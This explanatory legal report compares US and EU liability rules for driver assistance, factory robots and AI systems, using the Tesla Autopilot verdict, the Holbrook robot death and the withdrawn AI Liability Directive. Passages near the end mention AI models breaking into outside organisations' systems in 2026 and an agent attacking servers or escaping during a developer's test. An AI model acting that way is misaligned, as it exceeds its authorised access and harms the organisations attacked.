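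Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident. McGee's use of the accelerator is a strong argument against the braking theory, since a driver who presses it is telling the car to go. It is a weaker argument against the other two theories, because geofencing or a camera might have intervened before he reached for his phone. But nobody can be sure how he would have driven without Autopilot, and Tesla dismissed the experts' opinions on this as speculation.

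### The jury's percentages

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). The jury put Angulo's loss at $70 million and the Benavides family's at about $59 million. In Florida, a defendant generally pays only for its own share, so Tesla owes $23.1 million to Angulo and $19.5 million to the estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.6 million.

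Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or at least reduce the award. It argued that Florida law allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another case, *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla argued that the evidence in the two cases was materially identical.

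Bloom refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), the ruling exhausted Tesla's options in the trial court.

The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

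The table shows what Tesla would owe if the appeal court accepted different parts of its case.

| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages no higher than compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
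| No punitive damages, and total losses valued at $69 million | $22.8 million | none | $22.8 million |
| Tesla not liable | none | none | none |

### A truck without driver assistance

Tesla warned that the verdict would lead manufacturers to abandon safety features, because they could face large damages when a driver misused one. A later trial gives this warning some support. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America* (2026), an account by the winning law firm, describes a fatal accident with a truck that had no driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs argued that the lack of one made the truck defective. The jury disagreed and assigned no fault to the manufacturer, 85% to the driver and his employer, and 15% to the person who died.

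The plaintiffs in the Tesla case did not object to driver assistance as such, but to Tesla letting people use it on the wrong roads without watching them closely enough, and giving it a name that overstated what it could do. A manufacturer can install automatic braking without doing any of that, so the two verdicts are weak evidence that leaving a safety feature out is cheaper than installing it. Two verdicts from juries that heard different evidence also do not establish a general rule.

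### The same crash in a European court

Motor insurance is compulsory throughout the EU, and victims can claim directly from the insurer of the car that hit them. If the Florida crash had happened there, Angulo would probably have started with such a claim, and the insurer would then have had to decide whether to seek part of the money from Tesla.

If the victims did sue the manufacturer, professional judges would decide the case and give written reasons. The Florida jury gave percentages and sums in its verdict but did not explain which alleged defects persuaded it, so a European judge can learn little from the verdict about what makes driver assistance defective.

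A manufacturer that shares fault with a driver would also owe the victim more in the EU than in Florida. Suppose a victim loses €300,000 and a court attributes 67% of the damage to the driver and 33% to a defect in the car. Under Florida's rule, the manufacturer would owe the victim €99,000. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, it would owe the full €300,000, because a third party's carelessness does not reduce its liability. It could then try to recover €201,000 from the driver or the driver's insurer.

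The sums would be far smaller in Europe. Tesla described the Florida compensation as purely non-economic, covering suffering and not medical bills or lost income. German courts often award a close relative around €10,000 for grief. The Directive provides for compensation only, and most member states do not allow punitive damages in such cases, although Ireland, for example, permits them in narrow circumstances. German courts generally refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards.

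A European court would still hear some of the same arguments, because it also has to consider how a manufacturer presents its product and which kinds of misuse are foreseeable, such as a driver reaching for a phone. Tesla's argument that no other car had better technology would not settle the matter, because the court would judge the car by the safety people are entitled to expect, not by what is customary in the industry.

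The AI Act would do little to help the victims directly. The amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke lists the EU's vehicle approval rules in Section B of Annex I, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products covered by that section. The victims would have to look for a breach of vehicle safety law instead.

### The robot that killed Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook maintained robots at the Ventra Ionia factory in Michigan, which made trailer hitches. The production line had six zones separated by retractable walls. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door and wait for a green light. The robots in that zone then stopped, and its walls rose to keep out robots from neighboring zones.

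On 7 July 2015, a robot got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall from one zone into another. Holbrook shut down the robot's zone before entering it. To free the robot, she apparently climbed over the 37-inch wall into the neighbouring zone, which was still running. Sensors there wrongly registered that a place for a new part was empty, and a robot from a third zone swung in with a part and crushed her head. Within hours, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would stop the whole line.

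Her husband sued the companies behind the line. The rulings show how differently the law can treat them.

| Company | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One of the robot makers | None of its robots were near the accident | Out of the case in August 2019 |
| FANUC | Made the robots on the line | Dismissed by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Bought the robots and ordered the line | Dismissed in September 2021 |
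| Prodomax | Integrator that designed, built and installed the line | Product liability claims allowed to continue in September 2021 |
| Ventra Ionia | Employer | Not sued |

According to the law firm Butler Snow (2019), the first robot maker left the case early because its engineer attended an informal inspection of the site and confirmed in an affidavit that the company's robots were elsewhere. Flex-N-Gate left because both sides agreed that it was neither a manufacturer nor a seller under Michigan's product liability statute.

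The remaining defendant, Prodomax, argued that Holbrook had misused the line by ignoring the safety procedure. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (Jarbou, 2021), the federal judge accepted that this was misuse. But under Michigan law, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people from crossing between zones. The company had therefore foreseen what Holbrook did. Its defense was not helped by the fact that nobody had reported wall-climbing before, or that it expected workers to follow the rules.

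The ruling did not establish that the line was defective. The judge compared the line to a chainsaw, which may be as safe as a chainsaw can be even though people can misuse it in many foreseeable ways. No reported judgment appears to show how the claims against Prodomax ended.

Holbrook's husband also argued that the control software was not a product, so that he could sue for ordinary negligence and avoid a statutory cap on product liability damages. The judge held that the software was a product, or at least part of the line's design, because the robots could not have worked together without it. The cap therefore applied. In *Software Liability* (2022), the law firm Faegre Drinker suggests that this ruling may be an outlier, since American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product. The EU's new Directive also treats software as a product, but does not let member states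 cap compensation.

In the New York case *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), a robot's gripper arm hit a General Motors employee in the head. The claims against the suppliers failed because the components they delivered were not defective in themselves, and General Motors had integrated them into its own production system. A company that only sells a robot arm is thus less likely to be held liable than one that decides where the arm moves and what makes it stop.

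Integrators may in turn try to hold the robot maker responsible. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp* (Thrash, 2026), an integrator that had agreed to automate a manufacturer's production sued the robot maker Kuka for fraud in a dispute over a machinery sale. A federal judge in Georgia rejected part of the case before trial and let the rest continue.

There appears to be no comparable European ruling that examines each company's role in a robot accident, but the Michigan judge's reasoning on foreseeable misuse would fit European law well. In the example of the robot arm that fails to detect a crouching worker, a sign warning workers not to crouch would show that the robot maker knew they might.

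### Why injured workers rarely sue the employer

A workplace safety investigation found that Ventra Ionia, Holbrook's employer, had not used the required lockout procedure, which keeps machines switched off during maintenance. Food Manufacturing reports a fine of $7,000. Holbrook's husband still sued only the suppliers, because workers' compensation is normally the "exclusive remedy" against an employer under Michigan law. Under such laws, workers receive benefits without having to prove fault, and in exchange they give up the right to sue their employer for more.

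The benefits may be disputed even when they are modest. Ventra stopped paying in April 2016, claiming that Holbrook had acted outside the scope of her employment, and later settled for $125,000.

Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of Ventra, tried to use the same protection. It argued that if it was a separate company, it was not liable for what Ventra's staff had done, and if it was the same company, it was shielded as the employer. Jarbou rejected this argument in an earlier opinion, from November 2020, because there was evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees had helped test and install the line. A parent company that helps set up a robot can therefore be liable for its own mistakes.

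Many European countries have similar systems. In Germany, an injured worker can generally sue the employer only if it caused the accident intentionally. In France, the worker can get additional compensation if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary precautions.

German accident insurance covers treatment, rehabilitation and much of the lost income, but not pain and suffering. Pain and suffering made up €50,000 of the €200,000 loss for the worker with the broken shoulder, who can realistically recover that part only from the robot maker or the vision firm. The insurer can also recover its payments from these companies, so they may face two claimants while the factory faces none.

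This can be unfair to the robot maker if the factory was partly to blame. Suppose a court would hold the factory 40% responsible for the accident because it had skipped maintenance. The robot maker cannot recover that share, since the insurance system shields the factory. German courts have long dealt with this by reducing the worker's claim against the outside company, in this example from €200,000 to €120,000. It is doubtful whether this is compatible with the Product Liability Directive's rule on third parties, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

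### Who counts as the manufacturer of a production line

European machinery law separates the responsibilities of robot makers and integrators in advance. On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

A robot arm that cannot perform a specific task by itself is "partly completed machinery". A group of machines arranged and controlled to function as a whole is itself machinery. An integrator in Prodomax's position that markets the whole line under its own name would therefore normally be the line's manufacturer, and would have to make sure that the robots are safe together. A factory that assembles a line for its own use is also a manufacturer.

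Somebody who substantially modifies a machine later takes on the manufacturer's duties too. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that anyone who modifies machinery will have to assess the risk. The change can be physical or digital, but it counts only if it meets several conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes additional protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

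The last condition makes this definition narrower than the AI Act's. If the factory retrains the robot's vision model on staff in orange overalls and the model then fails to detect a visitor in a grey coat, the risk has increased. If the robot now needs a light barrier connected to its safety controls, the factory has probably made a substantial modification. If the factory could remove the danger by restoring the old model, it can argue that no additional protection was needed.

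Whether the retraining is a substantial modification also affects compensation, because the Product Liability Directive adopts the threshold in the relevant safety law. If it is not, the factory does not become liable as a manufacturer. The robot maker might also escape liability by proving that the defect arose from a change outside its control. The worker would then have only accident insurance. A court that wanted to avoid this result could ask what protection the robot needed after retraining, rather than whether the factory could have undone the change.

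### Safety components that learn

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation requires an outside assessment for six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament, two of these categories are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

Under the regulation, these systems also must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year. After an accident, these records could show whether the robot's software had detected a person nearby.

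The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks it covers more than many technologists would assume. A model that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a vision model that the vision firm trained once and froze before sale. A narrow reading would exclude such a model because it no longer evolves, while a wider reading would include it because its behaviour emerged from machine learning rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

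The additional AI requirements for machinery will apply only to high-risk systems, and a safety component is high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment. If a frozen model is not self-evolving, and no other category requires an outside assessment, the robot maker could avoid both the assessment and the additional requirements. Excluding frozen models fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but including them fits the term's purpose better, because freezing a model does not make its mistakes any easier to predict.

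### What the 2026 amendment means for robot builders and factories

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. High-risk AI in such products is now subject only to the Act's classification rule and a few provisions on testing, amendments to other laws and transitional matters.

A robot builder therefore no longer has a provider's duties under the AI Act for the safety system in its robot, and the Act's fines do not apply to the builder. The builder must instead comply with the Machinery Regulation. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of that regulation, so the fine for the same failure could differ between Germany and Poland.

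The Commission's matching AI requirements for machinery can take effect only after Parliament and the Council have had two months to object, a period either can extend by another two. Until machinery has its own technical standards for AI, the amending European Union regulation allows robot builders to follow the standards written for the AI Act and be presumed to meet the matching machinery requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet either, so this will help builders only once the standards bodies finish them.

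The main change for a factory is that the deployer duties in Article 26 no longer cover the robot's safety system. Workplace safety law still requires employers to provide suitable equipment, maintain it and train their staff, but it was not written for image recognition. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect people who install or use machines, so a government could add specific duties for factories that use AI.

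A factory can still be a deployer under the AI Act if the same equipment also monitors and evaluates workers' performance, which remains on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For example, if the camera that stops the robot arm also measures how quickly each worker fits a part, the factory will have a deployer's duties for the measuring from December 2027. It would have to inform the workers before using the camera to rate them, but the Act would not require it to tell them that the camera also controls when the robot stops.

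The move should not weaken an injured worker's claim for compensation, because a breach of the machinery rules can also lead a court to presume a defect. Those rules have always been meant to prevent physical injuries, so the robot maker could hardly argue that they protect only the public at large.

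## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the campaign to revive it

The Product Liability Directive does not cover ordinary deployers, so claims against them depend on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In September 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, and some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) want to revive it.

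### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered non-contractual claims for damages where someone's fault had caused an AI system to produce a harmful output or fail to produce one it should have. Both companies and individuals could have used it, and it was not limited to injuries and property damage. But national law would still have defined fault and determined which losses count. The directive would only have changed how claimants could prove their case.

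First, courts could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Someone who had not yet sued could have asked for an order if the company had refused to provide the evidence and the known facts made a claim plausible. Courts could also have ordered disclosure from a company outside the lawsuit, which the Product Liability Directive does not allow under its disclosure rule. If a defendant ignored an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

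Second, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. A deployer of a high-risk system would have breached such a duty by ignoring the instructions for use, for example. Failing to register a system would not have counted as such a breach.

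### A claim over a lift door

Suppose a property company owns an office building with a lift, and an AI model uses camera images to keep the lift doors open while somebody stands between them. The instructions require the owner to clean the camera lens every week, but nobody has cleaned it for two months. The doors close on a visitor and break her wrist, which costs her €18,000 in lost earnings and treatment.

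Under an ordinary fault rule, the visitor has to prove that the owner neglected the lens and that this caused the model to miss her. Neglect is hard to prove because only the owner has the maintenance records. The causal link is harder still, because the model might have missed her even with a clean lens.

Under the proposed directive, she could have asked a court to order disclosure of the maintenance records and the system's logs. If these confirmed the neglect, the court would have presumed that the neglect caused the error, since a dirty lens is reasonably likely to affect what a model detects. The owner could have rebutted the presumption by recreating the scene with a clean lens and showing that the model still failed.

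The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal's recitals also excluded damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only given advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than without AI. The exclusion could have ruled out many claims, because high-risk systems often advise a person who makes the final decision. If an ambulance call handler accepted a wrong priority from the software, the ambulance service could have argued that the handler's decision caused the delay. The Commission's reasoning is weak where staff nearly always follow the system. The Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in itself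 because lenders relied on it so heavily.

### Parliament's earlier call for strict liability

Parliament had asked for more in October 2020. It adopted a resolution by the German conservative Axel Voss that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to *AI liability directive*, a European Parliament page that tracks the proposal. An operator was, roughly, whoever controlled the risks of running a system and benefited from it, so the term included many deployers. If the lift's AI model had counted as high-risk, the property company would have had to compensate the visitor even if it had cleaned the lens every day.

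The Commission postponed this idea, arguing that national legal traditions differed and that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available. Most businesses in its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate, while consumer organisations strongly supported it. The 2022 proposal therefore only required the Commission to reconsider strict liability and the need for insurance after five years.

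### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

Governments had shown little interest from the start, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Parliament suspended its work until lawmakers had agreed on the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent an updated text that placed more responsibility on deployers. On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

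Some critics blame the withdrawal on pressure from Washington. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament was divided. In May 2025, its Internal Market Committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it.

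However, national governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, had held only preliminary discussions. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, was interested in continuing them. The Commission was therefore predicting that talks would fail, without waiting for their outcome.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the proposal let countries keep rules more favourable to claimants. But the withdrawal leaves even the rules on evidence to each country. Voss told Euronews (2025) that the result would be a "fragmented patchwork of 27 different national legal systems". Virkkunen's objection is a better argument for a directly applicable regulation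 than for withdrawal. The think tank CEPS called for such a regulation two weeks after the announcement, in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025).

### The same accident in Germany and France

National tort law now governs fault-based claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes. The visitor's chances of succeeding with such a claim therefore depend on which country the lift is in.

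In Germany, she would sue the owner under section 823(1) of the Civil Code. A building's owner must take reasonable precautions to protect visitors, and she must prove that the owner failed to do so and that this caused her injury. The court may infer the causal link if the owner broke a safety rule and the accident is typical of what the rule is meant to prevent. The owner can defeat that inference by showing that something else may well have caused the accident, for instance that the model often misses people in dark coats. The owner is not liable if it followed the instructions and had no reason to doubt the model.

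In France, Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. The keeper is whoever uses, directs and controls the thing, and courts presume that this is the owner. Because the doors were moving and hit the visitor, the court would also presume that they caused the injury. To avoid liability, the owner would have to show that the accident was caused by an outside event it could neither foresee nor prevent. A fault inside the lift is not an outside event, and proof that the owner was careful is not a defence.

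| What happened | Owner's liability in Germany | Owner's liability in France |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleaned the lens for two months | €18,000, if the visitor proves the neglect and the causal link | €18,000 |
| The owner cleaned the lens every week, but the model still missed the visitor | Nothing | €18,000 |
| The owner cleaned the lens every week, and the visitor was 25% to blame | Nothing | €13,500 |

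The French rule may be less useful for other AI failures. Courts developed it for physical things, and it is uncertain whether it covers standalone software, such as a program that scores loan applicants. The lift's owner could also argue that the maker remained the keeper of the AI model, since French courts have sometimes distinguished control over how a thing is used from control over its internal structure. If the court agreed, the visitor would have to claim from the maker.

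### The renewed debate in Parliament

Soon after the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked it to update the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Their campaign gained support after AI models broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer of 2026.

In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI with a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if the charger explodes in somebody's house.

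The new Product Liability Directive already treats AI software on the market much like that charger. Her comparison is more useful if the charger explodes in the manufacturer's laboratory and burns down the house next door. Product liability would not apply because the manufacturer never put that charger on the market, and a developer whose model escapes during a test could use the same defence. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, raises a related problem in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A manufacturer can argue that it did not intend a product to leave its control, and Gori asks whether that should be enough or whether somebody should examine what the company did to prevent it.

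Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, opposes new rules. She said that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Benifei answers that fines under the Act punish companies but do not compensate victims (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Kokalari's position is easier to defend as a call for patience, since the Act's high-risk duties and the new product liability rules have not yet had time to work.

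The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but in the October debate he proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements.

Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela told Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had repeatedly said at a Dublin summit that month that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

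### The cost to industry

Euronews reported that technology companies' representatives also say the new Product Liability Directive already deals with liability. Supporters of the withdrawal, including Virkkunen, have argued that more liability rules could stifle innovation and investment. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, the German Green MEP Lagodinsky (2025) replies that scrapping the AI Liability Directive will cause what the Commission wants to avoid.

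In 2022, the Commission expected the directive to help industry. It cited a survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability as an external obstacle. It also estimated that clearer rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. Nobody can check that forecast because the proposal never became law.

Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, argues in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules apply only after harm occurs and do not require companies to change how they design or make AI systems. But Zenner accepts that companies would probably need insurance. The premium could be a real cost for a small firm, even if its system never harmed anyone.

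### Proposals that go further

Two studies for the Parliament recommended going further than the 2022 text. The first, by the law professor Philipp Hacker, appeared in September 2024 and proposed turning the directive into a regulation and extending it to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* cites discrimination as an example of a gap in product liability law that the directive was meant to fill.

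The second study, by Andrea Bertolini, followed in July 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, the study found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI and called for a separate strict liability regime. Neither study supports restoring the old text unchanged.

Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such rules might cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they would not help the visitor in the lift or a rejected job applicant.

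Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability for AI with the rule in many countries that a tiger's owner must pay for any injury the animal causes, however careful the owner was. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Strict liability is a danger for open-source developers because they cannot switch off copies of their models that others have downloaded. If developers had to pay for their customers' mistakes, they might prefer to do the customers' work themselves.

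### Whether existing law leaves victims without a remedy

Opponents of a new act can reasonably ask which harms existing law does not cover. The table lists five cases that may fall outside the Product Liability Directive.

| Harm | Claim available now | Would the 2022 proposal have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A careless deployer injures a visitor | Fault-based liability in Germany, liability as keeper in France | Yes, especially in Germany |
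| Hiring software discriminates against an applicant | Discrimination law, usually against the employer, and sometimes the GDPR | Partly, if the employer did not assess the applicant itself |
| A bank's AI system wrongly freezes a customer's account, and the customer's unpaid supplier loses €40,000 | Fault-based liability in France, usually nothing in Germany | Not in Germany |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's servers during a developer's test | Fault-based liability under national law | Probably very little |
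| A lift injures a visitor although it was not defective and its owner was careful | Liability as keeper in France, nothing in Germany | No |

The rejected applicant has a remedy but may struggle to use it. EU discrimination law requires the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But the Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. Under the withdrawn directive, a court order to disclose how the software had ranked other applicants could have provided the facts the applicant needed.

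The unpaid supplier has no contract with the bank, so in Germany it would need to show that the bank broke a protective law or caused the loss intentionally. The 2022 proposal would not have changed this, because national law would still have determined which losses count.

The company whose servers the agent attacked would have to prove that the developer was careless. The proposed disclosure rule would not have helped the company obtain the developer's test records, because it covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory is not normally one. The presumption might have applied if causation was excessively difficult to prove, but the company would still have had to prove the breach of duty. Van Sparrentak's call for an act that covers testing addresses this gap better than Agius Saliba's call to restore the old directive.

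The Commission and industry are right that victims have some legal basis for a claim in most of these cases. Benifei is also right that fault and causation are too hard to prove, and the 2022 proposal would have helped most with that problem. It would not have helped the supplier or the visitor injured without anyone's fault. Helping them would require new rules on who is liable and for which losses, and governments that were reluctant to ease the burden of proof are unlikely to accept such rules more readily.

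Parliament cannot introduce such a law itself. It can ask the Commission to propose one, as it did in 2020, and the Council would then have to agree to the proposal. When the Commission announced the withdrawal, it said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It does not appear to have announced a new liability proposal by early December 2026.
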